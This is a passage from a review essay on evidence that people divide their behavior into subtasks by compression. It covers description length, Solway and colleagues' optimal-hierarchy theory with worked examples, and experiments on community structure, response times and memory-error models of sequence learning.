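# Evidence that people structure their own behavior by compression

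## What it means to say that behavior is compressed

People do most things in parts. Someone cooking dinner chooses a recipe, buys the ingredients and prepares the food, and each of these steps divides into smaller ones, down to single hand movements. Psychologists call behavior with this structure hierarchical, and they have several theories of why the divisions fall where they do. One group of theories, drawn from the study of data compression, holds that people prefer behavior with a short description. On this view, a cook treats "prepare a tomato" as a unit because the same movements recur with every tomato, so one stored copy can serve for all of them.

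The divisions are hard to observe. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, give the example of making tomato sauce, where preparing the tomatoes contains preparing one tomato, which contains slicing it. An observer sees only the sequence wash, slice, slice, wash, slice, slice, with nothing to mark where a unit ends. A cook who had memorized the sequence as a list, or who decided on each movement as it came, could produce the same sequence. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs such as pauses, errors, choices between equally good routes, and answers to questions. The demonstrator is the person whose behavior they watch and whose goals or subtasks they try to infer.

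### States, policies and subtasks

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act for reward. A state is a situation the agent can be in. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. For example, "when the water boils, add the pasta" is one entry in a cook's policy. A task graph is a map of a task in which points are states and lines are the moves between them. The points might be street corners for a delivery driver or arrangements of the pieces for someone solving a puzzle. Planning means finding a path from the current state to the goal.

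A subtask is a part of a task that has its own end point and can be used as a single step in a larger plan. Boiling water is a subtask of cooking pasta, and also of cooking rice or making tea. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) define subtasks formally using the "option" from reinforcement learning. An option has a set of states in which it can begin, a policy that governs behavior while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. A decomposition is a particular way of dividing a task into subtasks. Even a short task has many possible decompositions, and a theory of hierarchical behavior has to predict which one people will use.

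### Description length

According to compression theories, people divide their behavior into parts in a way that makes its description short. Description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to write something down in a given code. A good code uses few bits for common items and many for rare ones.

Suppose a robot walks in half of its steps, switches on a light in a quarter of them, and turns left or right in an eighth each. A code could use two bits for each of the four instructions, but writing Walk as 0, Light as 10, Left as 110 and Right as 111 lowers the average to 1.75 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without commas. This requirement limits the supply of short codewords. If 0 stands for Walk, every other codeword must begin with 1, so Walk uses up half of the supply. Light's two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword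 of *n* bits uses up 1/2ⁿ. The average length is lowest when each item's share of the supply equals its probability *P*. Setting 1/2ⁿ equal to *P* gives *n* = −log₂ *P*.

An item with probability one half takes one bit to encode, an item with probability one eighth takes three, and each halving of the probability adds a bit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats this link between probabilities and code lengths as the most important observation in the subject. Saying that a model makes some behavior probable is equivalent to saying that the behavior has a short description in the code that corresponds to the model, so a psychological theory stated only in terms of probabilities can turn out to be a compression theory.

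Data can be compressed when it contains regularities. Grünwald contrasts two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and any code fixed beforehand has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening it by more than 20 bits. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the preferred explanation *H* of some data *D* is the one with the smallest total *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), where *L*(*H*) is the length of the explanation and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the length of the data written with its help. Adding detail to a vague explanation makes it longer but leaves less of the data to be spelled out.

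A robot's route makes the sum concrete. Correa and colleagues asked people to write programs for the robot in the puzzle game Lightbot, and one of their puzzles has a solution of 18 instructions. Those 18 contain the run Walk, Walk, Walk, Light three times. A programmer can give the run a name, write it out once, and call it by name wherever it occurs. The three copies, 12 instructions in all, disappear from the main list. Three calls take their place, and the definition adds four instructions:

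18 − 12 + 3 + 4 = 13

In MDL terms, the definition is the explanation, with a length of 4, and the shortened main list is the data written with its help, with a length of 9. More generally, naming a run of *m* instructions that occurs *k* times saves *km* − *k* − *m* instructions. This is 12 − 3 − 4 = 5 for the run above, and zero for a run of two instructions that occurs twice. Naming the whole route as a single unit adds one instruction, because the definition still contains all 18 instructions and the main list must call it. *SkillZip* (2026), which describes a method for shortening the written procedures of software agents, states the same rule in words, that sharing is worthwhile when defining something once and referring to it takes less text than repeating it.

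The figure of 13 counts every instruction as one unit, and counting in bits gives a smaller saving. Written out in full, the route needs six symbols (Lightbot's five actions and an end mark), and its 18 instructions and end mark take about 49 bits at log₂ 6 bits each. The version with a named run needs a seventh symbol for the name and a second end mark, and its 15 symbols take about 42 bits at log₂ 7 bits each. The saving therefore falls from 28 percent to 14. With a less repetitive route, the two ways of counting could favor different decompositions. Grünwald raises this as a general difficulty for the simple form of MDL, since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. For very long data, the choice between general-purpose programming languages hardly matters, because the description lengths they give differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference can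 matter for shorter data, such as these 18 instructions and most of what psychologists record.

### Three claims that share a word

Psychologists can mean quite different things when they write that people compress their behavior. Correa and colleagues list work on planning, memory for sequences and ignoring perceptual detail together as applications of description length. These lines of work are mathematically connected, but each makes a separate claim about people, which can be true even if the others are false.

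One claim is that people store the solutions to many tasks compactly. Solway and colleagues define the best decomposition of an environment this way, as the one that gives the shortest total code for the solutions to all the tasks a person may face there. A cook who expects to make many different dinners should keep "boil water" as a subtask because it shortens the total code for all of them, whatever tonight's dinner is. To support this claim, an experiment has to give people a variety of tasks in one setting and show that they divide the setting where doing so shortens the total code for the whole set, not merely where it suits the current task.

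The collection of tasks can be one that the person expects but has not yet met. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, had 60 people build patterns on a ten-by-ten grid out of simple shapes and operations. Participants could save any intermediate result as a "helper" for later patterns. Half of them worked through a series in which each pattern extended an earlier one, so that a learner who compressed past solutions would do well. The other half saw groups of four patterns with a hidden shared part, arranged so that helpers chosen for the patterns still to come would be more useful than helpers chosen for the patterns already solved. People's choices of helpers were consistent with compression of the expected tasks, and the algorithms that compress only past solutions could not reproduce those choices. This supports the claim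 that people compress across tasks, but it also makes the compression harder for an observer to identify, because a record of what the person did doesn't show what they were expecting.

A separate claim is that people may compress a single sequence. A person who has to remember a telephone number, a melody or a series of button presses may store it as a few chunks, each a run of items or actions stored and produced as one unit. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) make this precise by proposing a small mental language for sequences of two sounds or colors, with instructions for staying on the same item, switching to the other, and repeating a pattern. The longer a sequence's shortest formula in this language, the harder the sequence should be for people. AAABBBAAABBB should then be no harder than AAABBB, although it is twice as long, since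 both formulas have two instructions and two digits. Evidence supports the claim if difficulty follows the length of the formula rather than the length of the sequence. Planton and colleagues tested this using people's ratings of complexity and how well they noticed a wrong item. Hesitations can also be evidence, because a person who unpacks one unit after another should slow down between units. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) reports that recall errors rose with the complexity of the program that a model inferred for each segment, and that responses slowed where the model placed a boundary between parts of the program.

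*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* gives a reason to distinguish subtasks from action chunks. In a subtask's policy, each action depends on the current state, whereas psychologists often define an action chunk as a sequence that a person carries out without checking the states in between. If a chair has moved, someone with the subtask "get to the kitchen" walks around it, while someone following a memorized chunk of steps bumps into it. Evidence that people memorize sequences as chunks is therefore weak evidence that they plan in subtasks.

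The remaining claim concerns how closely people's actions depend on their situation. Policy complexity measures this dependence as the number of bits of information that a person's choice of action carries about the state. It is zero for a cook who adds the same amount of salt to every pot and high for one who treats every dish differently. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, argue that people with limited capacity give up some reward in order to act with lower policy complexity. This is policy compression, and it can occur without dividing a task into subtasks. The evidence for it comes from the pattern of people's mistakes. Suppose there are three possible responses, one of which is best in two situations and another in a third. In the third situation, a person who is careless should choose the two wrong responses equally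 often, while a person who compresses should favor the one that is best in the other two situations. This bias should grow when there is more to remember or less time to respond.

Another difference is that MDL codes are lossless, while policy compression discards information and changes the behavior itself. A reader of an MDL description can recover the original exactly, and the 13-instruction program sends the robot along the same 18 steps as before. The two kinds of compression can overlap, since a person carrying out a familiar chunk no longer needs to look at the situation between actions. But evidence that hurried people fall back on their favorite response does not show that they divide tasks in the way that gives the shortest code.

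### From a short description to a person's intentions

Computer scientists also use description length to help programs find subtasks in unlabeled recordings of behavior. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Options via Compression* that very different sets of subtasks can account for the same recordings. One subtask for each entire recording reproduces the data perfectly, and so does one subtask for each single step. They therefore add a penalty equal to the number of subtasks in a recording times the average number of bits needed to name one. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) likewise picks the skills that give the shortest description of the recordings. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, first cut recordings of the video game Minecraft into segments and then compress the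 list of segments with a procedure called Sequitur. Sequitur replaces any pair of neighboring symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, and deletes any new symbol that ends up being used only once.

These methods can be useful without matching anything in a demonstrator's mind. Jiang and colleagues want subtasks that help an artificial agent learn new tasks faster. Harvey and colleagues check their segments against events in the game, such as a change in what the player carries, and their demonstrators were themselves programs. On Grünwald's account, using MDL does not require believing that simpler models are more likely to be true. But which subtasks a cook had in mind is a question of fact, and the shortest description of the cooking could be wrong about them. Evidence that people structure their own behavior by compression might be a reason to trust the shortest description.

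The answer depends partly on what the observer hopes to recover, because "intention" can mean at least three things: the final goal (here, a finished dinner), the subtasks the person actually used while planning, or the subtasks the person would give if asked. A method may find one of these and miss the others. For instance, *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) searches for the task that minimizes the joint length of the task and the demonstrations, so it aims to recover what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Two cooks planning the same dinner can divide the work differently, and correctly identifying the dinner would not reveal that difference.

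We also can't assume that people report the subtasks they use. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) let people learn their way around small networks of locations, then asked which location they would set as a subgoal for particular trips. People had already made some of these trips, taking one of several equally short routes. The route they took agreed with the subgoal they later named in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 70.5 percent for routes chosen at random among the shortest ones. The difference is statistically solid but small. The wording of the question also mattered. Answers about subgoals and answers about places to visit along the way had a correlation of 0.98 across locations. Asking where people would like to be able to teleport, which might seem equivalent, produced answers that correlated with either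 of the others at only 0.58.

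## Theory: the division of a task that gives the shortest code

The wrong subtasks can make learning slower than having no subtasks at all. Solway and colleagues simulated agents that learned by trial and error to cross a floor of four rooms. An agent that already knew how to reach each doorway learned the shortest route much faster than an agent with no subtasks. An agent that instead knew how to reach the corners of the rooms learned much more slowly than either. To tell good divisions of a task from bad ones, Solway and colleagues score each by a probability, and the division with the highest score has the shortest total code.

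### How to score a division

The candidates are all the ways of cutting a task graph into connected regions, including leaving it whole. Each region has one subtask for each exit, which is a state just outside the region that someone inside can reach in one move. A room with two doorways therefore has two subtasks. A person can call a subtask at the start of a task or at a border state, a state with a neighbor outside the region. The subtask runs until the person leaves the region.

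The data are the shortest paths for every pair of start and goal, written as a list of states with the move that the person makes in each. Solway and colleagues treat each division as a statistical model of these data. Their score is the model evidence, which is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over all settings of its parameters. The parameters here are the entries in a person's policies. Each task has its own top-level policy, in which an entry can be a single move or a call to a subtask. Each subtask has a policy too, which contains only single moves and stays the same in every task that uses it. For data *D*, a division *M* and a full set of policies *π*, the evidence is

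*P*(*D*|*M*) = Σ *P*(*D*|*π*) × *P*(*π*|*M*)

where the sum runs over every possible *π*.

Two assumptions reduce this sum to counting. The first is that the policies are deterministic, so *P*(*D*|*π*) is one if a set of policies produces exactly the right paths and zero otherwise. The second is that all sets of policies are equally probable beforehand. The evidence is then the fraction of all possible sets of policies that produce the right paths.

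Finding this fraction takes one pass through the data. At the beginning every entry is open. If the first move fixes an entry that had three possible values, only a third of the sets of policies remain. The next newly fixed entry might have two possible values, which leaves half of that third. An entry that an earlier path has already fixed rules out nothing more. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers of choices at the newly fixed entries, then

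*P*(*D*|*M*) = 1/*n*₁ × 1/*n*₂ × 1/*n*₃ × …

For an entry in a subtask's policy, *n* is the number of moves available in that state. For a top-level entry, *n* is the number of moves plus the number of subtasks the person could call there. The first step of a subtask can fix two entries, the top-level call and the subtask's own first move. While the subtask runs, the top-level entries for the states it passes through can take any value, so they don't reduce the fraction.

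In one example, the map is two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a line from C to D. Without a division, a trip from A to E requires choosing one of two moves at A, one of three at C and one of three at D, which multiplies the evidence by 1/18. If each triangle is a region, there are three options at A, the two moves and the subtask "go to D". The subtask's own policy requires choosing one of two moves at A and one of three at C. At D there are four options, the three moves and a subtask that leads back. The trip now multiplies the evidence by 1/(3 × 2 × 3 × 4), or 1/72, so the division lowers the evidence at first. But a later trip from A to F reuses the subtask's policy and requires only the top-level choices at A and D, so it multiplies the evidence by 1/12, compared with 1/18 without the division.

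### Code length and trial and error

A choice among *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, so taking the negative logarithm of the evidence turns the product into a sum of code lengths. The division with the highest evidence therefore gives the shortest code for the whole set of solutions. In this code, the subtasks' policies correspond to the definition in the Lightbot program, and the top-level policies correspond to the shortened main list.

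Solway and colleagues conclude that the division with the highest evidence also gives the lowest geometric mean number of attempts needed to learn the tasks. Suppose someone guesses an entire policy for a task at random and guesses again from scratch if it fails. If the right path depends on three entries with two choices each, a guess succeeds one time in eight, so the person needs eight attempts on average. Multiplying these averages for all tasks and subtasks gives one divided by the evidence. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of a product of *n* numbers, so it is lowest when the evidence is highest. Of the four ways of dividing the rooms that they compared, dividing at the doorways had the lowest mean, 685 attempts, and the highest mean was 65,947.

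This is a narrow sense of "easy to learn". In a geometric mean, cutting a task from 1,000 attempts to 500 counts as much as cutting another from 10 to 5. Someone who wanted to minimize total time might prefer a division that helps with the hardest tasks. The imagined learner also keeps nothing from a failed attempt, even if every move but the last was right. A planner who searches more sensibly would need different numbers of attempts, so the best subtasks may differ too.

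### Three small maps

The two triangles allow 30 trips, counting each direction separately. The code is 73.9 bits long if the map is left whole and 82.9 bits long if it is cut at the line between C and D, so the best decomposition has no subtasks.

The result is different for ten places in a row, each connected only to its neighbors. The 90 possible trips contain 330 steps in total. Each step takes one bit to specify left or right, except the 18 departures from the ends of the row, which take none because there is only one way to go. The undivided total is therefore 312 bits. Dividing the row in the middle reduces the total to about 303.5. For example, the trip from the second place to the ninth drops from seven bits to 5.2 once there is a subtask for leaving the left half. The person chooses among three options at the second place and again at the sixth, which takes 1.58 bits each time,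 and then between two options at each of the next two places, which takes one bit each time.

A third example is the ten-location town that Solway and colleagues built for one of their experiments. Every location has three neighbors, and a single line connects the town's two halves. The table shows how the bits are divided on each map, with every figure rounded separately.

| Map | Division | Trips within a half | Trips between halves | Subtasks' policies | Total bits |
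|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | None | 14.3 | 59.5 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Two triangles | At the joining line | 20.7 | 55.0 | 7.2 | 82.9 |
| Row of ten | None | 72.0 | 240.0 | 0 | 312.0 |
| Row of ten | In the middle | 98.7 | 196.8 | 8.0 | 303.5 |
| Town of ten | None | 82.4 | 269.4 | 0 | 351.9 |
| Town of ten | At the joining line | 99.0 | 211.7 | 15.8 | 326.6 |

Dividing a task always lengthens the code for local trips, because the subtask is one more option to choose among at the start even when it's useless. It also adds the code for the subtasks' own policies. All the savings come from longer trips, which on the triangles are too short to save much. A row needs at least ten places before cutting it in the middle shortens the total code. A row of eight takes 154 bits whole and about 165 divided, and a row of nine takes 224 whole and about 228 divided.

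Dividing the row of ten saves a modest amount of trial and error. Over its 90 tasks, the 312 bits for the undivided row correspond to a geometric mean of about 11.1 attempts per task, and the 303.5 bits for the divided row to about 10.4. The location of the cut also matters. Splitting the row into three places and seven takes about 315 bits, and splitting it into three, four and three takes about 319, both more than leaving it whole.

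### Why the cuts tend to fall at bottlenecks

Dividing the town saves 25 bits and dividing the row saves 8.5, although both have ten places and one line across the cut. The two halves of the town are communities, groups of states densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the graph. The line between them is a bottleneck, a state or move through which most routes between communities must pass. Inside a community there are several ways to go at every step, so spelling out the route to the exit takes many bits. With a subtask, the code spells out that route once instead of on every trip.

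Cutting somewhere else would usually create more exits. Each exit needs its own subtask, with a policy for every state in the region, and each subtask adds an option at the top level. A good cut therefore crosses few lines but lies on many of the paths. In the four rooms, the doorways have both properties. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The best division Solway and colleagues found for it has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. With three disks there are 27 arrangements and 39 possible moves between them. The largest disk can move only when the two smaller ones are both on the remaining peg, so just three of the 39 moves cross between regions.

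Computer scientists already had algorithms that find communities in networks, some of which work by compressing random walks. Solway and colleagues see their theory as a reason to use such methods to choose subtasks and as a standard for judging them, but they note that the theory and the methods won't always agree. For example, the row of ten has no densely connected groups, but the middle cut still shortens the code because 50 of the 90 trips pass through it. People who divided the town at the joining line might be minimizing code length or just noticing bottlenecks. A row would be a better test, but the predicted benefit is less than 3 percent, so a strong effect seems unlikely.

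### What the result depends on

The calculation requires a list of the tasks a person expects to face. Solway and colleagues use every pair of start and goal, all equally likely, although their general argument allows any set of tasks. This choice can determine whether the subtasks shorten the code. They lengthen it from 72 bits to 98.7 for someone who only makes trips within one half of the row, but shorten it from 240 bits to about 205, including the subtasks' policies, for someone who always crosses the middle.

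The calculation also starts from the finished solutions. McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel, in *Efficient state-space modularization for planning*, object that these may be hard to obtain, and that the hierarchy is obsolete once someone has them. The second objection seems too strong, since a shorter code still saves memory after the problems are solved. The first would be serious if the theory described how people find their subtasks, but Solway and colleagues say explicitly that they are not proposing that people literally compute the model evidence from solutions known in advance. They suggest that people might arrive at similar divisions by learning to predict what comes next, which can reveal communities without any calculation over whole paths. On this reading, the theory predicts which subtasks people end up with but doesn't explain how they find them.

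McNamee and colleagues offer an alternative that requires only the map. They imagine a planner who searches at random, and measure the average number of bits needed to describe the planner's paths to the goal. The best division minimizes the total bits for searching across regions and then within them. This method also uses description length, but it measures the search for a solution instead of the solution itself. As with the cut in the middle of the row, it sometimes splits areas that have no internal bottleneck, such as a large uniform room, which it divides into equal parts. In a T-shaped maze, it makes the junction a separate region.

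McNamee and colleagues also give a formula for the number of bits needed to record the division itself, which Solway and colleagues leave out. For ten states, recording which of two regions each one belongs to takes ten bits more than recording that there is only one region. McNamee and colleagues ignore these bits in their own examples because they are few compared with the bits needed for searching, and because they are stored in long-term memory. But they matter on the small maps, where adding ten bits would more than cancel the 8.5 bits saved by dividing the row. Dividing the town would still save about 15 bits.

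The rule about where a person can call a subtask also matters. If people could call one from any state in a region, every top-level choice there would have an extra option. The divided row would then take 362 bits, more than the 312 for the undivided row. The divided town would take about 340 bits, still less than the 352 for the undivided town. Unlike the prediction for the town, the prediction for the row depends on details of the code that no experiment has settled.

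Solway and colleagues restrict the hierarchy to two levels to keep the computation manageable, so a subtask can contain single moves but not other subtasks. Even a cook's plan for tomato sauce has more than two levels. Without nesting, two subtasks that share a stretch of path must each store it, which makes the code longer than necessary and might change which division is best. The general theory allows deeper hierarchies, but the divisions Solway and colleagues report are the best only among those with two levels.

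They also assume that a person who has a subtask for part of a path always uses it. They call this assumption mild but necessary for their proofs. If people could instead walk that part move by move, more than one setting of the relevant entries would produce the same path. The evidence would then be a sum over these settings, and the simple product would no longer hold. People presumably do ignore a familiar subtask sometimes, for instance when the goal is already in sight.

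Many trips have several shortest paths, but a deterministic subtask needs the same path every time, so Solway and colleagues broke ties by adding small fixed random amounts to the lengths of the moves. For some graphs, the best division changed slightly depending on which paths this selected. In the rooms, it always separated the four rooms at the doorways, but sometimes it also made a single state near the middle of a room into its own region. To avoid this, they sampled 100,000 sets of paths and kept the set whose use of each line was closest to the average over all shortest paths. In the town, the choice of paths changes the total by less than two bits out of 327.

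Even with the paths settled, finding the best division takes a large search. Each line on the map can be kept or cut, which gives about 550 billion combinations for the 39 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, though many produce the same regions. Solway and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates so far, and ran it 500 times for this puzzle. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best division.

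Applying the theory to other maps has required further choices. In their 2023 study of small networks, Correa and colleagues could check every division because their graphs had only eight states, and they averaged the code length over ten ways of breaking ties. But they had to exclude trivial divisions, so wherever a graph allowed it, they considered only divisions with at least two regions, each containing at least one state away from the border. The two triangles and the row of eight suggest why they needed this rule, since the shortest code for maps of that size may well have no subtasks. A comparison on such graphs therefore tests a modified theory, in which people must divide the map even if doing so doesn't shorten the code. Correa and colleagues also had to decide which states a division implies as subgoals, because the boundary between two regions has a state on either side, and they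 gave all border states equal weight.

### Description length as a preference among subgoals

A theory of planning can also use description length without any fixed division of the map. In *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016) use it to decide how likely each state is to come to mind as a subgoal. They define a program as a starting state, a policy and the state where the policy leads. A program of length *ℓ* gets a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so one of length three has a weight of 1/8. A state's prior probability of being a subgoal is proportional to the total weight of all the programs that end there. States that many short programs lead to therefore get high priors.

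To solve a problem, their simulated planner draws candidate subgoals from this prior. It favors a subgoal if short programs lead to it from the current subgoal and from it to the final goal, and it repeats this step until it has a complete route. Many such searches run in parallel, and their results count as votes for a plan. The planner chooses new subgoals for each problem, whereas a person in Solway and colleagues' theory reuses one set of subtasks across tasks. The prior depends only on the map, so it needs no list of solved problems. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, but the planner can do so once and reuse the result. The same researchers had earlier found that a sample of 100,000 policies approximated it well.

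On the Tower of Hanoi, the two theories treat bottlenecks in opposite ways. In Donnarumma and colleagues' calculation, each of the six arrangements at a bottleneck has a prior of 0.0355, slightly below the 0.037 that an even spread over all 27 arrangements would give. Only the three arrangements with all the disks on one peg have lower priors, at 0.026. The six arrangements one move away from those three have the highest, at 0.0465. Donnarumma and colleagues argue that low priors at bottlenecks make people less likely to plan routes through them. The effect looks fragile, because 12 of the 18 arrangements with higher priors than the bottlenecks exceed them by only about 1 percent.

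Both accounts predict that when two routes are equally long, people will prefer the one that crosses fewer bottlenecks. Solway and colleagues treat each crossing as a subgoal that the person has to keep in mind, which takes effort, while Donnarumma and colleagues treat a crossing as an unlikely subgoal. A player's choice to avoid a second crossing therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the player thinks of the bottleneck as a subgoal or seldom thinks of it at all.

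## Experiments in which people watch or follow a stream of events

Solway and colleagues suggested that people might find good subtasks by learning what tends to follow what. This would require people to pick up communities from experience, without seeing a map. Several experiments test whether people can do this, using long streams of images or sounds. A computer chooses the order by following the lines of a hidden graph, and the person only watches, listens or reacts.

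### Breaks in a stream of images

Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, used a graph of 15 images in three communities of five. Within a community, every pair of images is connected except the two border images, each of which is connected to one image in another community. A random walk moves to any of an image's four neighbors with equal probability, so one move in ten, on average, crosses between communities.

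People watched such a stream for about half an hour without being told about the communities, according to Princeton University's *Subconscious mental categories help brain sort through everyday experiences* (2013). Thirty people then pressed a key whenever they felt the sequence had reached a natural breaking point. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports that they pressed significantly more often at moves between communities than at moves within them.

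The equal probabilities matter because of a well-known theory, consistent with many earlier findings, that people perceive a new event when something unexpected happens. *Network architectures supporting learnability* (Zurn and Bassett, 2020) gives the example of a baby who hears a stream of syllables and places a break between words where one syllable rarely follows another. In the stream of images, every move from the current image is equally likely, so someone who knows the graph and predicts from that image should find each move equally surprising, at two bits.

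On a random walk, people might instead press when a new community begins because its first image looks less familiar. The walk stays in a community for about ten images at a time, so the same images keep coming back, while the first image from a new community hasn't appeared for a while. Schapiro and colleagues therefore also used Hamiltonian paths, which visit every image exactly once. People marked the communities about as well on these paths as on random walks, so repetition is an unlikely cause.

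Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network* that Hamiltonian paths also have a weakness. The next image becomes easier to predict as the path uses up the images in a community, until the move to another community is certain. People could learn this pattern without learning the communities. Each kind of walk avoids the other's weakness, since the random walk keeps the probabilities equal and the Hamiltonian path removes the repeats.

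People can be only slightly more likely to mark a break at a crossing between communities of images than elsewhere. Ezzyat and Clements (2024), in *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, had 34 people watch 1,400 images and then mark breaks in another 1,200. In the second part, they temporarily swapped some border images with inner images, which created crossings that the participants had not seen before. People marked a break at 19.0 percent of the familiar crossings, 18.3 percent of the new ones and 14.0 percent of all other moves. About 86 percent of the moves stayed within a community, so more than four-fifths of the marked breaks were not at crossings, and an observer who took each marked break as the end of a unit would usually be wrong.

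Ezzyat and Clements also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Between 250 and 450 milliseconds after an image appeared, the response was stronger at familiar crossings than at new crossings or other moves. People with a stronger response to new crossings marked more of them as breaks (a correlation of 0.52), but for familiar crossings the correlation was about zero. People therefore seem to mark breaks both where they have learned that one group of images ends and where something unexpected happens. The signals were weak, though. A program that used the recordings to tell new crossings from familiar ones scored 0.523, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

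### Slower responses at crossings

Response times can show what people expect without anyone asking them about breaks. In *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory* (2020), Lynn, Kahn and colleagues showed people a row of five squares, one or two of which lit up, and asked them to press the matching keys. The 15 possible combinations were the points of the graph, and each sequence was 1,500 combinations long. People responded 35 milliseconds more slowly when the sequence crossed between communities than when it stayed inside one. They were also 23 milliseconds faster overall on this graph than on a grid that had no communities but the same four equally likely moves from every point. Zurn and Bassett note that someone who had learned the probabilities perfectly would show neither effect.

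The slowing depends on the route through the graph. Karuza, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Process reveals structure*, asked about 60 people to judge whether each image in a stream was rotated. One group saw a random walk, another saw Eulerian paths, which use every line once, and a third saw Hamiltonian paths. People in the first two groups slowed down on entering a new community. In the Hamiltonian group, the estimated slowing was an eighth of that in the random group and not distinguishable from zero. Repetition explained part of the difference between the random and Hamiltonian groups, which shrank by about half but remained significant after accounting for how recently and how often each image had appeared.

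Karuza and colleagues conclude that people form expectations about communities when they see the same connections repeatedly within a short time, which Hamiltonian paths prevent. But at least two of the 14 moves in each Hamiltonian path go between communities, compared with one in ten on a random walk, so people also have more chances to get used to these crossings.

A person who has already learned the graph may still slow down on a Hamiltonian path. Lynn and colleagues gave 120 people 700 steps of random walk and then mixed in short Hamiltonian stretches, where responses at crossings were 36 milliseconds slower. This would suggest that the route matters mainly while people are learning, but Schapiro and colleagues also trained people on random walks first and found no slowing on Hamiltonian paths. They attributed the slowing on random walks to repetition and argued that people can perceive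 breaks without it. Key presses and response times may therefore measure different things. Karuza and colleagues tried to collect both from the same people, but the key presses showed no sign of learning, and the data were too poor to show why.

### Communities from faulty memory

The main alternative to the compression explanation is that people notice communities because they misremember which image followed which. To learn the graph exactly, a person must recall the previous image each time one appears and add one to the count for that pair. Lynn and colleagues suppose that people sometimes recall an earlier image instead. Most of these mistakes link two images from the same community, because the walk stays in each community for a while. The two images on either side of a crossing between communities have no neighbor in common, so recalling the image one step too far back never strengthens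 the link between them.

To work out how large the mistakes should be, Lynn and colleagues assume that the brain trades accuracy against mental effort. If Δ*t* is the number of steps by which a person misses the right image, and *Q* gives the probability of each miss, then the best *Q* minimizes

*F*(*Q*) = *βE*(*Q*) − *S*(*Q*)

Here *E* is the average miss and *S* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the misses are. A precise memory has low entropy, and the theory treats this precision as costly. The number *β* sets how much accuracy is worth compared with effort. The solution is

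*P*(Δ*t*) = (1 − e^−*β*) e^−*β*Δ*t*

so each further step back is less likely by the same factor. After long experience, the person's table of expected probabilities is

*Â* = (1 − e^−*β*) *A* (*I* − e^−*β* *A*)^−1

where *A* is the table of true probabilities and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula averages the chances of getting from one image to another in one step, two steps, three steps and so on, using *P* as the weights. If *β* is very large, the expected probabilities are exact. If it is close to zero, every image seems equally likely to follow every other. Communities stand out only in between.

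For people between these extremes on random walks, the average *β* was 0.30. Taken literally, this means they recalled the right image 26 percent of the time and missed by an average of about three steps. The table shows what the formula gives for the graph with three communities at this value of *β*.

| Move | True probability | Expected probability at *β* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Between two inner images of a community | 0.25 | 0.183 |
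| Between an inner and a border image of a community | 0.25 | 0.163 |
| Across to another community | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Between the two border images of a community | 0 | 0.095 |
| From a border image to an inner image of the community next door | 0 | 0.038 |

Lynn and colleagues assume that response time falls linearly as the expected probability rises, and they estimate an average drop of 735 milliseconds as the probability goes from zero to one. Moves within a community have an expected probability about 0.064 higher, on average, than crossings between communities, so crossings should be about 47 milliseconds slower. The measured slowing of 35 milliseconds is reasonably close, especially since it includes people for whom the model predicts no slowing. Of the 358 sequences, 40 fit best with perfect memory and 73 with no knowledge of the graph.

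On random walks, the model predicted response times better than models in which people keep exact counts of what follows one, two and three steps later. But on Hamiltonian stretches, a model with exact one-step counts did better after a correction for the number of parameters.

Lynn and colleagues also measured the memory errors directly. People saw a stream of letters and said whether each one matched the letter one, two or three places earlier. When they wrongly said yes, the letter had usually appeared close to the right place, and the errors fell off with distance at a rate of *β* = 0.32, close to the average from the response times. Across individuals, however, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.28, so a person's letter errors only weakly predicted the estimate from their response times.

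The most informative test used a graph with no communities, so discovering communities can't explain the result. The graph's 15 points form a ring, and each connects to the two nearest points on either side. In each sequence of 1,500 items, Lynn and colleagues inserted 50 moves that the ring doesn't allow, of which 20 were between points two steps apart, 20 three steps apart and ten four steps apart. The 78 participants had never seen any of these moves, so if they kept exact counts, all of the moves would be equally surprising. But people slowed by 38 milliseconds for the two-step jumps and by 63 milliseconds for the longer ones. The memory-error model predicts this difference, because linking points that are farther apart takes a larger mistake about order.

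### Moves that people never heard

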